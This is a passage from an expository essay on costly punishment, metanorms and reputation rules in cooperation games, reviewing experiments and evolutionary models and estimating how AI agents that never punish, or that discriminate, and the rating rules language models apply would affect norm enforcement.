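| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strangers** | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| **Partners** | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Among partners, 82.5% gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Players who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than their partners' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of their earnings. In 89% of cases among partners, a player punished for giving less than all 20 tokens gave more in the next round.

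Punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money, so groups at first earned less with it than without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round onwards, but strangers did so only in the last two rounds. In a 2002 follow-up, outlined in Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, Fehr and Gächter let players pay 1 unit to take 3 from a low contributor. Cooperation again rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it.

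In the longer version of the first paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) attribute the difference to a mix of player types. Without fines, people who want to discipline a free rider can only stop contributing themselves, so a few selfish players bring down everyone else's contributions. With fines, the punishers keep the selfish players contributing, which gives people who contribute only if others do a reason to continue. *The nature of human altruism* (2003) makes the more general claim that, depending on the environment, a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate, or a few egoists can lead many altruists to defect.

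No AI agents took part in these experiments, but we can use the payoffs to work out how adding them would affect punishment. If three players give 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 they would earn by also giving 20. Three punishment points cut the 44 to 30.8, which is enough to make free riding unprofitable. Three people can assign one point each at a cost of 1 token per person. If two of the three are agents that never punish, the remaining person can still deter the free rider but has to spend 4 tokens to do it.

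An always-contributing agent might also help enforcement. People in the experiment punished others for contributing less than the group's average, and among partners each token below it drew about 0.4 punishment points. An agent that gives 20 tokens every round raises that average. If people judge each other against the agent's contributions as they would against a person's, the humans in the group could punish low contributors more, though the agent would pay none of the cost.

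### Why punishers lose ground

In the five-player example, a punisher loses 0.1 for each defector among its four partners. It therefore earns less than a second-order free rider, who contributes but never fines, by 0.4 times the share of defectors in the population. The gap is 0.08 per round at 20% defectors, 0.02 at 5%, and 0.004 at 1%.

The pressure to stop punishing therefore fades as punishment succeeds. With the copying rule from the earlier examples and β = 1, a punisher who compares earnings with a second-order free rider stops punishing with probability 0.52 when 20% defect, and 0.501 when 1% defect. With no defectors, the two earn the same and only neutral drift remains. If one player in a population of 100 punishers stops punishing, the number of non-punishers has about a 1 in 67 chance of drifting up to 67, the point at which defecting starts to earn more than cooperating. Everyone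 still cooperates at that point, as with tit-for-tat and ALLC, and nobody can tell from players' contributions who would punish a defector.

A small, steady inflow of defectors, however, helps keep reciprocators common but gradually reduces the number of punishers, because punishing defectors lowers punishers' payoffs but not those of second-order free riders.

Losing punishers to AI agents could also be harder to undo than losing reciprocators, who can recover once defectors have outcompeted the unconditional cooperators. When punishers fall below a third, defection spreads, so each remaining punisher has more defectors to fine and punishing becomes even less attractive. A lone punisher among defectors loses 0.4 on its contribution and another 0.4 on fines.

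### When punishing pays for itself

If punishers always do worse than those who leave punishment to them, we need to explain why any punishers exist. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) gave an early answer. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise one of its results, punishment can spread at first if the punisher personally gains more from punishing than they lose by it, but it cannot rise above a modest frequency, because cooperators who do not punish exploit those who do.

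In the five-player game, suppose the same people meet every round, one of them defects, and one punisher fines the defector without effect. If a second player also starts fining, defection is no longer profitable. Once the defector starts cooperating, every other player gains 0.6 a round, including the second punisher, who gave up only 0.1 for each round of fines. A third punisher would add nothing, so punishing is worthwhile for the second punisher but not for any after that.

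*When Punishment Pays* goes further, arguing that in repeated games with the same players, punishment is self-interested across a wide range of the conditions typical of economic experiments, and so poses no second-order dilemma. This weakens the case against AI agents in stable groups. If an agent replaces one of two punishers, another member can gain by punishing instead, though each may wait for someone else to do it. This also depends on defectors responding to fines, as most of Fehr and Gächter's did. Among strangers, punishers lack this incentive because the reformed defector's contributions benefit the next group.

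Weaker enforcement is a loss only if the norm is worth enforcing, and costly punishment can also sustain norms that do a group no good, as Boyd and Richerson's "anything else" implies. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, gives the example of aggressive moralisers who stop a community from adopting a better practice.

### Competition between groups

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003) looked for an explanation of costly punishment that also covers people who never meet again. They assumed many groups, with the more cooperative ones more likely to survive and replace the others. Within a group, punishers earn less than second-order free riders. But Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) note in *Via Freedom to Coercion* that selection against punishers in this model is weak when they are common, because there is little to punish. Competition between groups can then outweigh that selection.

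In the five-player game without fines, a contributor always earns 0.4 less than a defector. With fines, when 5% defect, a punisher earns only 0.02 less than a contributor who does not punish. Because this disadvantage is twenty times smaller, competition between groups can preserve punishment far more easily than it can preserve contributing without fines.

According to Guala, models of this type need people within a group to be fairly alike and groups to differ from one another. AI agents could undermine the second condition. If every market or organisation uses agents from the same few companies, and none of those agents punishes, groups will differ less in how much they enforce norms, so competition between groups will have less variation to act on. Nobody has shown how large this effect would be.

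*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) changes a different assumption of earlier models, that each punisher acts alone. People often join forces against a free rider when punishing is worthwhile. In the 2010 model, a lone punisher loses but several together can gain, according to Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*. In the five-player game, a punisher who first checked that a second would join in would never lose 0.1 by imposing a fine too small to deter. Under such an arrangement, an agent that openly stayed out of punishment would do less damage than one that promised to join in and then did not.

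### The freedom to stay out

Hauert and colleagues start from the hardest case: a single population, random groups, and players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Their game has the same five players, contribution of 1 and multiplier of 3 as the example above, but each fine takes 1 from the defector and costs the punisher 0.3. They add the option of staying out of the game for a safe income of 1. For a population of 100 in which new strategies appear very rarely, they calculated how much time it spends with each type:

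| | Punishers | Contributors who do not punish | Defectors | Nonparticipants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone must play** | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| **Players may stay out, no punishment** | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| **Players may stay out, with punishment** | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| **Punishers also fine those who stay out** | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

The option to stay out lets the population escape from defection. Defectors earn nothing from each other, so players do better by leaving. Once most have left, the few who still play form small groups. In a group of two, each contribution returns 1.5 to the player who makes it, so contributing pays even for a selfish player. Contributors multiply, and defectors are rare for a while. Punishers can then spread because they have almost nobody to punish. Once established, punishers keep defectors out until second-order free riders replace the punishers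 by drift, and the cycle starts again.

Stricter punishment does not help much. Fining those who stay out means they can no longer avoid punishment by not taking part, and it cuts the punishers' share from 72% to 40%. Fining contributors who fail to punish makes little difference in this model, because punishers, non-punishing contributors and defectors are rarely present at the same time.

The result depends on people being able to opt out of the joint project, neither contributing to it nor benefiting from it, which Hauert and colleagues note is impossible for something like a stable climate. Leaving must also yield more than staying in a project where everyone defects. AI agents that always take part and always contribute can break this second condition. If such agents make up a share a of the population and everyone else defects, a defector earns 2.4a on average. When a is above 42%,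 this is more than the safe income of 1, so defectors have no reason to leave, groups stay large, and punishers lose their chance to spread.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

All of this would matter less if people rarely use costly punishment in ordinary life. Guala distinguishes a narrow reading of the experiments, that they measure a real psychological tendency under controlled conditions, from a wide reading, that they reproduce what sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. Guala accepts that the narrow reading may be useful but finds no evidence that the small egalitarian societies anthropologists study enforce cooperation through costly punishment. In historical studies, people typically solve such problems with institutions that coordinate punishment, make it less costly and give members a longer future together.

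Cross-cultural experiments support the narrow reading. *Costly Punishment Across Human* reports that all 15 populations in its sample showed some willingness to punish at a cost, though the amount varied widely. *More altruistic punishment in* found that people in larger, more complex societies punished more on behalf of others than people in small-scale societies. This makes costly punishment less plausible as the original foundation of human cooperation, but strangers in a large market might still use it. Both findings come from games, however, so neither provides the field evidence Guala requested.

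People have good reasons to punish less outside a laboratory. Fehr and Gächter's players did not know who had fined them. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* lists the risks real punishers face, including injury, retaliation and the loss of relationships with the person punished or with onlookers. As its title indicates, the less risky option of voicing disapproval is less effective at sustaining cooperation in the long run.

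If Guala is right, an AI agent that never pays to fine others would weaken enforcement little in most markets, because few of the people it replaces would have paid either. It would matter more whether the agent refuses to deal with cheats, reports them, and helps fund the institution that punishes them. The replacement argument applies most directly where enforcement depends on individuals, such as volunteers who spend their own time pursuing people who abuse a shared resource.

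## Punishing those who do not punish

If contributors leave punishment to others because it saves them money, an obvious fix is to fine them for it. In the five-player game with one defector, three players who fine the defector and one contributor who fines nobody, that contributor gains 1.4 and each punisher gains 1.3. One of the punishers now pays a further 0.1 to fine that contributor 0.3.

| Player | Gains |
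|---|---|
| **Defector** | 1.5 |
| **Contributor who fines nobody** | 1.1 |
| **Contributors who fine only the defector** | 1.3 |
| **Contributor who fines both** | 1.2 |

Leaving the punishment of defectors to others is no longer profitable. But the player who also punished non-punishers earns less than the two who fined only the defector, so players now have an incentive to free-ride on the punishment of non-punishers.

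### Axelrod's metanorms game

Axelrod studied this fix in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He used the term "metanorm" for the rule that people must punish those who see a violation and let it pass. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model and set out its rules in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

In each round, twenty players each get a chance to defect. A defector gains 3 and every other player loses 1. Before choosing, a player learns S, a random number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance that any given other player will see a defection. Each player has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each between 0 and 1. A player defects if its boldness exceeds S, and punishes a defection it has seen with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The punisher loses 2 and the defector loses 9. After four rounds, players who scored well above average leave two offspring, those well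 below leave none and the rest leave one, with occasional mutations.

Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations each and got three different outcomes, but he correctly concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Punishing others lowers a player's own score, so vengeful players lose ground to those who don't punish, and bold players then do better.

The metanorms game adds one step. When a player sees a defection and lets it pass, each of the 18 remaining players notices with the same probability S, and punishes the omission with the same vengefulness and at the same prices. The norm held in all five of Axelrod's runs. The expected fines show why, if everybody is fully vengeful:

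| Chance of being seen | Expected fine for defecting (which earns 3) | Expected fine for letting a defection pass (which saves 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 85.5 | 81 |
| **10%** | 17.1 | 16.2 |
| **1%** | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Only in the bottom row does either offence pay. That row turned out to matter a great deal.

### The same game, run for longer

Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

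Once the norm works, the only defections left are those that hardly anyone is likely to see. A player who sees one and ignores it is just as unlikely to be caught, so forgiving players gain an advantage. As they spread, fewer players punish those who ignore defections, which makes it safe to ignore more visible defections too, and eventually boldness returns. Drift can have the same result, as it does among tit-for-tat players, because vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score while nobody defects.

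The result also depended on very large fines. A player can gain 3 from defecting in a round but be fined up to 171 for it, and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the fine for not punishing and the cost of imposing it by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered these smaller values more realistic, since people who complain to a latecomer seldom complain to colleagues who stay silent. Three other rules for choosing which players reproduce also made collapse more likely.

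Raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost all runs. The greater temptation led to more visible defections, so players who ignored them were caught more often. Apparently, a metanorm stays in use only if violations are regular.

Enforcing a norm this way also depends on the same people punishing both defectors and bystanders who do not punish them. Axelrod built this in by giving each player a single vengefulness trait that governs both kinds of punishment. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without that link, because players could follow it without bearing the burden of enforcing it.

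### Two ways to stop the regress

If the traits are separate, somebody has to punish those who don't punish bystanders, and so on without end. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) doubt that people do this at every level. They argue that a few levels are enough, because people have less to punish at each one.

In their model, cooperators defect by mistake with a small probability e, and punishers forget to punish with the same probability. When nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, a group of N has about N × e defections to punish per round. Punishing bystanders requires two mistakes, a defection and then a failure to punish it, so the payoff punishers lose by doing it is smaller by another factor of N × e. Punishing those who fail to punish bystanders requires three mistakes.

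People in the model mostly copy those who earn more, but they also lean slightly towards whatever the majority does. At some level, the cost of punishing becomes so small that this conformity outweighs it. Punishment at that level is then stable, which makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to cooperation itself. The conformity needed at level i, as a share of the total weight people give to conformity and earnings, is roughly

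(e × cost of punishing / loss when punished) × (N × e)^(i − 1)

With a 1% error rate and the prices of the five-player game, this gives:

| Whom people punish | Punisher's cost per round | Conformity needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Defectors** | 0.005 | 0.33% |
| **Those who do not punish defectors** | 0.00025 | 0.017% |
| **Those who do not punish the bystanders** | 0.00001 | 0.0008% |

Without punishment, conformity would have to exceed 50% to sustain cooperation, which Henrich and Boyd reject as implausible because no new behaviour could then spread. In their own model, the disadvantage of punishing shrinks from one level to the next only if groups average less than one mistake per round, which at a 1% error rate means fewer than 100 people. Conformity also stabilises whatever is already common, including defection without punishment, so Henrich and Boyd need competition between groups to explain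 how the cooperative outcome spreads.

In this argument, the cost falls with each level because failures to punish are rare, but an AI agent that never punishes fails every time. If one of the five players is such an agent, every defection leaves at least one non-punisher to punish, so the cost stays at about 0.005 at every level and adding levels no longer helps. The damage is small in this example, because a conformity of about 0.6% would still be enough, even if people count the agent among those they copy. But if agents made up more than half of the players people observe, conformity would favour not punishing.

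The other way to stop the regress is to collect the money for punishment in advance. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compare individual fines with a punishment fund that players pay into before the joint project begins. They liken it to paying towards a police force. The fund fines defectors and can also fine cooperators who haven't paid into it. These non-payers are easy to identify because a missing payment, unlike an unwillingness to fine, is visible even when nobody defects.

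As in the model by Hauert and colleagues, players may also stay out of the project for a safe income. In a population of 100 where players always copy higher earners and very rarely try anything new, the long-run shares are:

| Punishment available | If only defectors risk a fine | If cooperators who do not punish, or do not pay, risk one too |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual fines** | 94% punishers | 94% punishers |
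| **Fund** | 14% fund payers | 100% fund payers |
| **Both** | 95% individual punishers, under 1% fund payers | 100% fund payers |

Fining cooperators who don't punish makes no difference when individuals do the punishing, but it determines whether a shared punishment fund survives. In laboratory experiments, players likewise switched from fining each other individually to using a fund when those who didn't pay into it also risked a fine.

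A fund costs money even when there is nobody to punish. In the simulations by Sigmund and colleagues, each player earns 2 units per round under full cooperation and pays 0.7 units of that into the fund. If players can't opt out of the project, everyone ends up defecting under either system. The model also leaves out who controls the fund and players who punish cooperators, both of which matter in practice.

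### Whom people actually punish

Models of metanorms assume that people given a second chance to punish will use it on those who did not punish the first time. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, gave 128 students at Brown University that chance. Groups of four stayed together for 18 rounds, and players could pay 25 cents to fine someone in their group a dollar. After every third round they saw how much each person had fined low, average and high contributors, and could fine one another again at the same price. In half the sessions they saw and could fine only their own group at this stage. In the other half they saw all 16 people in the room, without knowing who belonged to their group.

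In the own-group version 64% of players used the second stage at least once, and in the other version 48% did. But they didn't aim it at people who had left punishment to others. Players who had punished, whomever they had punished, attracted more fines than players who hadn't. For each dollar of earlier fines, a punisher lost on average:

| Earlier fines on | Own group visible | Whole session visible |
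|---|---|---|
| **Low contributors** | $0.29 | $0.38 |
| **High contributors** | $0.86 | $0.49 |

Someone who spent 25 cents fining a free rider could therefore expect to lose at least as much again in the second stage. Some of the second-stage fines were revenge by low contributors on those who had punished them. People who were fined for punishing free riders did so less afterwards. An AI agent that never punished would have fared better in this stage than the people enforcing the norm.

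The second stage did some good by protecting high contributors. Cinyabuguma and colleagues also re-examined earlier experiments and found that fines on a group's top contributor made up 18% of all punishment in two American experiments. The share was 32% among Fehr and Gächter's partners but only 8.5% among their strangers. In the American groups, about 70% of these fines by value came from people who had been punished in the previous round. They couldn't see who had punished them, so they fined the most likely suspects.

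This antisocial punishment partly offsets the effect of ordinary fines. Among Fehr and Gächter's partners, each punishment point given to a top contributor was associated with a decrease of about 1.2 tokens in that player's next contribution, while each point given to the lowest contributor was associated with an increase of about 1 token. Over all ten rounds, these partners earned slightly less with punishment (23.7 tokens a round) than without it (24.5). With the second stage, by contrast, fines on top contributors declined over the session and stopped by the last round.

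The published version of *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2006) reports that second-order punishment slightly improved contributions and efficiency overall, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Other experiments also give the metanorm little support. In *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kiyonari and Barclay (2008) ran three experiments in which people played a cooperative game and could punish or reward one another. Participants neither punished non-punishers nor rewarded punishers. They didn't think better of punishers, even when the non-punishers were plainly unwilling to use sanctions. They did support people who rewarded cooperators, by rewarding them or by punishing those who gave no rewards. Mathew (2017) notes that when experiments allow second-order punishment, many subjects punish enforcers instead of free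 riders.

*When do we punish people who don't?* (Martin, Jordan, Rand and Cushman, 2019) found, in both economic games and everyday scenarios, that people punish observers who let a wrongdoer off, but punish victims who do the same less, and sometimes not at all. If people judge AI agents the same way, they would excuse a purchasing agent that pays a padded bill, since its own side bears the loss, and blame an agent that moderates a marketplace and ignores padded bills.

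### Fining an agent that cannot change

None of these models and experiments includes an AI agent with a fixed strategy, so its effect has to be inferred from how fines work in them. A fine changes behaviour because the person fined decides to act differently, or because others see that this person earns less and copy someone else. A fixed agent won't act differently, though fining it might still discourage people from copying it. If nobody would copy it anyway, the punisher pays to fine it without changing anyone's behaviour.

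Punishing those who do not punish can greatly reduce the punisher's own payoff. Suppose five of the 20 players in Axelrod's metanorms game are agents that never defect and never punish, and the other 15 are fully vengeful people. When someone defects with a 50% chance of being seen, each of the other people expects to lose 1 point by punishing the defector. They lose another 2.5 points on average by punishing the agents that saw the defection and did nothing, and they will have to take that loss again the next time someone defects.

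People could keep punishing one another but not the agents. A person who ignores that defection would then expect to lose 58.5 instead of 81, still far more than the 2 they save by ignoring it. But anyone who finds enforcement tiresome can send an agent instead, and nobody will fine them for the agent's inaction.

The loophole closes if the owner is fined and can change what the agent does. In the five-player game, an owner whose agent never fines saves 0.1 per defector. One fine of 0.3 makes that a bad choice, as it would for a person. If only the developer can change the agent, the owner can still complain or switch products, but the developer may barely notice a few fines in one market. Fining the developer directly would require authority over it and information about how its agents behave in many markets, and fellow players usually have neither.

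A punishment fund requires less change to the agent, because the owner can pay into it without altering the agent's strategy. Antisocial punishment is also less likely to reduce such an agent's contributions. The agent would often be targeted as a top contributor, but it wouldn't respond by giving less, whereas people did.

In the market with the padded bills, 70 of the 125 buyers check, and padding stops being profitable once more than 75 do. Suppose the owners of the 25 purchasing agents pay for an inspector who checks a random sample of the bills that nobody else checks, strikes out false surcharges and fines the supplier 20, the same loss a checker inflicts. The inspector would need to check slightly more than one in eleven of those bills to make padding unprofitable. Each owner would be better off if the others paid, so contributions would have to be compulsory. The market's operator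 could enforce this, since it can see who has paid and can refuse entry to the agents of those who haven't.

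## How reputation systems judge those who help wrongdoers

A market operator can use people's records to turn away those who have not paid. Traders can do the same without an operator if they tell one another who cheated. Biologists call this kind of cooperation, in which people help those who have helped others, indirect reciprocity. It needs a rule for assigning reputations based on people's actions, and the usual rules differ on how to rate someone who helps a known cheat.

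### Four ways to rate a donor

In the standard model, two strangers meet for one round of the donation game. Only one of them, the donor, decides whether to help the other, the recipient. Observers then rate the donor good or bad, and discriminators act on that rating when they meet the donor later. Four rules dominate the literature. All four give a donor a good rating for helping a good recipient and a bad rating for refusing one. They disagree about bad recipients:

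| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | good |
| **Shunning** | bad | bad |
| **Stern judging** | bad | good |

Suppose 30% of a population are unconditional cooperators, 20% are defectors and 50% are discriminators. Everyone sees the same ratings and nobody makes mistakes. Let g be the share of people with a good rating, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen recipient has one.

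Under image scoring, unconditional cooperators always have a good rating and defectors never do. A discriminator has one only if its last recipient was good, which has probability g. So

g = 0.3 + 0.5g

which gives g = 0.6. Discriminators are good only 60% of the time, because they lose their rating whenever they refuse a cheat.

Under stern judging, discriminators are always good, since they help good recipients and refuse bad ones. An unconditional cooperator is good only if its last recipient was, with probability g. A defector is good if it happened to refuse a bad recipient, with probability 1 − g. So

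g = 0.5 + 0.3g + 0.2(1 − g)

which gives g = 0.7/0.9, or 78%. Unconditional cooperators are therefore good 78% of the time and defectors 22%.

The same method works for the other two rules. Under shunning it gives g = 0.8g, so g = 0: nobody who meets a bad recipient can come away with a good rating, and bad ratings spread to everyone. If b = 3 and c = 1, and each person is a donor once and a recipient once, the strategies earn:

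| Rule | Unconditional cooperators | Discriminators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| **Simple standing** | 1.40 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| **Shunning** | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Stern judging** | 1.07 | 1.62 | 1.23 |

Half the population discriminates, so a good rating is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 at the next meeting. Under image scoring, a discriminator that refuses to help a cheat saves 1 but loses 1.5, so it would do better to help everyone. Indiscriminate help therefore erodes enforcement under this rule. Under stern judging, an unconditional cooperator that helps a cheat loses 1 by helping and another 1.5 through its bad rating, and it ends up earning less than the defectors. Under simple standing, helping a cheat doesn't damage the helper's rating, but discriminators still earn more than unconditional cooperators because they avoid the loss of 1 each time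 they refuse a cheat.

Under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging, a discriminator earns more than a defector only if discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, here one third. If 50 unconditional cooperators joined 100 people with the mix above, discriminators would fall to exactly a third and would no longer earn more than defectors under any of the three rules. The rules do differ in whether they give people a reason to keep discriminating.

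### Protecting those who refuse

Image scoring was the first of these rules to attract wide attention. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot sustain cooperation when mistakes occur, but standing can, because it excuses a refusal if the recipient deserved it. *The importance of subjectivity in perceptual errors* (Takahashi and Mashima, 2006) explains why image scoring fails. Image scorers who refuse bad recipients get bad ratings themselves, so other image scorers refuse them. Unconditional cooperators avoid this penalty and multiply until defectors can take over.

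In the example, if 1% of attempts to help fail, somebody always has a bad rating, and unconditional cooperators keep replacing discriminators until discriminators make up only 34% of the population. At that point all three strategies earn the same, and a small random change is enough to let defectors spread. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, compared all four rules and found a range of mixed populations like this one only under image scoring. Under the other three, the population ends up with all discriminators or all defectors, depending on its starting mix.

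A rule that excuses refusing to help wrongdoers can also replace costly punishment. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) modelled groups that first face a joint project and then spend many rounds helping whichever member is in need. Anyone who doesn't contribute to the project loses their good standing for life. Discriminators contribute and then refuse to help people in bad standing, which doesn't harm their own standing. Unconditional cooperators also contribute, but they help everyone.

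Mistakes help discriminators in this model, although they put players who pay to fine others at a disadvantage. Some members are always in temporary bad standing for failing to help, and each time a discriminator refuses to help one of them, it saves a cost that an unconditional cooperator would pay. Defectors cannot invade as long as the later help is worth more than the cost of contributing. With groups of 100, an average of 20 rounds of help, a benefit of b = 2 and a cost of c = 1 per act of help, and a 5% failure rate, the threat of exclusion can support a contribution of up to about 18 units. Panchanathan and Boyd use a contribution of 5.

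Like fines, exclusion can enforce a norm that harms the group, because the condition doesn't depend on the size of the project's benefit. The model also doesn't explain how the practice begins. If only a few people refuse to help non-contributors, the practice cannot spread among people who ignore contributions, because each side regards the other as badly behaved. Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who contribute to the project but then accept help without giving any, and showed in a simplified version that they make cooperation break down. In the original model, however, anyone who refuses to help a member in good standing loses their own good standing, which would work against such people.

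### What the leading eight have in common

Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined every rule that rates a donor by its action, its own previous rating and the recipient's rating, and combined each with every way of acting on ratings, for a total of 4,096 combinations. Eight of these, now known as the leading eight, sustain a high level of cooperation and prevent any rare alternative strategy from spreading. The eight include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring or shunning.

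*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) sets out the "leading eight" norms for assigning reputations. Under all eight, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps its good rating. If the donor helps instead, four of the norms keep its rating good and four make it bad. A reputation system therefore has to protect donors who refuse to help bad recipients, but it can work without penalising those who help them.

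There is some evidence that reputation systems work better when they penalise people who help wrongdoers. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own rating rule. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging, which penalises helping wrongdoers, became the dominant rule whichever form of conflict they used. They attribute its success to its clarity, since every meeting has one good move and one bad one, and a single good move restores a lost reputation.

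### When people disagree about who is good

These results mostly assume that everybody holds the same opinion of a given person. When they do, the conditions that Glynatsi and colleagues derive imply that, with b = 3 and c = 1, a population of discriminators under simple standing or stern judging remains stable until about a third of all ratings are mistaken.

Private ratings are a more serious problem. Takahashi and Mashima describe how one misunderstanding can spread under the standing rule. Someone wrongly believes that a neighbour is bad and refuses to help. Others, who know the neighbour to be good, see an unjustified refusal and rate the refuser as bad. When they in turn refuse to help the refuser, people who haven't heard about the first refusal see this one as unjustified too. Unconditional cooperators never refuse to help, so they keep their good ratings.

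Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, give equations for ratings that people form separately. Applied to the population above, with very rare mistakes, they change the share of each type with a good rating as follows:

| Rule | Ratings | Unconditional cooperators | Discriminators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | shared | 100% | 60% | 0% |
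| | private | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| **Simple standing** | shared | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| | private | 100% | 94% | 19% |
| **Stern judging** | shared | 78% | 100% | 22% |
| | private | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Stern judging penalises indiscriminate help best, but it also depends most on observers agreeing about reputations. Under this rule, whether a donor acted well depends on what the observer thinks of the recipient, so every disagreement about one person creates another about the next, and the ratings become worthless. Image scoring is unaffected because it doesn't use the recipient's reputation.

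Researchers disagree about what to do when ratings are private. Takahashi and Mashima conclude that it becomes essential to give a bad rating to those who help bad recipients, and they favour the rule called shunning here ("the friend of my enemy is my enemy"). In the models by Pires and his co-authors, only rules close to image scoring preserve a moderate amount of cooperation. Part of the difference may arise because Takahashi and Mashima's simulations give everyone a clean record at the start of each generation, whereas the later models run until ratings settle, by which time few people have a good rating under shunning.

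Sasaki and colleagues suggest avoiding the dispute with a rule they call Staying. When the recipient is bad, observers leave the donor's rating unchanged. In the example, unconditional cooperators and discriminators then always have a good rating and defectors never do, whether ratings are shared or private. Discriminators earn more than unconditional cooperators, as they do under simple standing.

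Another remedy is to make ratings public again. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models an institution that judges everyone and broadcasts the result. With the right size and strictness, the institution can support at least as much cooperation as stern judging, whichever of the four rules its members use.

People also need to know the ratings. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, learning agents under image scoring cooperate if the weight they put on the future, times the chance that a partner sees their reputation, exceeds c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. With b = 3, c = 1 and a weight of 0.9, partners must see an agent's reputation at least 37% of the time.

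### An artificial agent that refuses

An AI agent that deals with many people could provide some of the missing agreement. Pires and Santos (2025) tested this in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, using a model of 100 adaptive players with private ratings. The "punishment dilemma" is that people who refuse to help a cheat look like cheats themselves to anyone who thinks well of the person they refused. With some probability, a player meets an artificial agent instead of another player. The agent does not adapt, and all copies of it share one opinion of each player.

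Without the agent, and with benefits three times the cost, cooperation was close to zero under every rule except image scoring, where it stayed below 65%. The effect of adding the agent depended on its strategy:

| Agent's strategy | Effect on cooperation among the adaptive players |
|---|---|
| **Discriminator** | rises under all four rules; a few meetings are enough under image scoring and simple standing, while shunning and stern judging need more and then jump to almost full cooperation |
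| **Unconditional cooperator** | falls under image scoring and simple standing; mostly stays at zero under the other two |
| **Defector** | falls in most cases |

The discriminating agent is useful because it learns from its own dealings with players and can tell defectors from cooperators better than the players can. It refuses to help defectors, which makes cooperation worthwhile and widens the gap between cooperators' and defectors' ratings. An agent that helps everyone does none of this and gives defectors an extra source of help.

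Once players met the discriminating agent often enough, most became unconditional cooperators and in effect relied on it to discriminate for them. If its owner then replaced it with a version that helped more readily, those players would be easy to exploit.

Pires and Santos also assume that people judge a machine only by whether it cooperates, regardless of who its partner is. They base this on research showing that people judge humans mainly by intentions and machines mainly by actions. Under this assumption, an unconditionally cooperative agent would keep a good rating even among people who apply stern judging to one another, while a discriminating agent would lose its good rating each time it refused to cooperate with a cheat. Cooperation was higher when people applied simple standing to the agent as well as to one another. The model involves no human participants, so it cannot show how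 strong this double standard is in practice.

### The rules language models apply

AI systems can also do the rating, for instance when someone asks a chatbot whether a neighbour behaved well. Pires and colleagues gave 21 language models 43,200 short descriptions of a person who helped or refused to help another, together with the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and asked for a verdict of good or bad. When the recipient was good, every model except Llama 2 7B broadly followed the leading eight.

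The models disagreed about both helping and refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation. Most approved of helping but differed over refusing, which put them between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards shunning and often disapproved of helping. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Verdicts also varied with the names of the people and the kind of help involved.

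Pires and colleagues then simulated populations in which everyone adopts the same rule, with benefits five times the cost and public ratings. The share of meetings in which donors helped was:

| Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 75% | 51% | 24% |

Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced the most cooperation of those compared when ratings were public, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both cases. A marketplace where traders consult different models may have private ratings even if all the traders see the same events.

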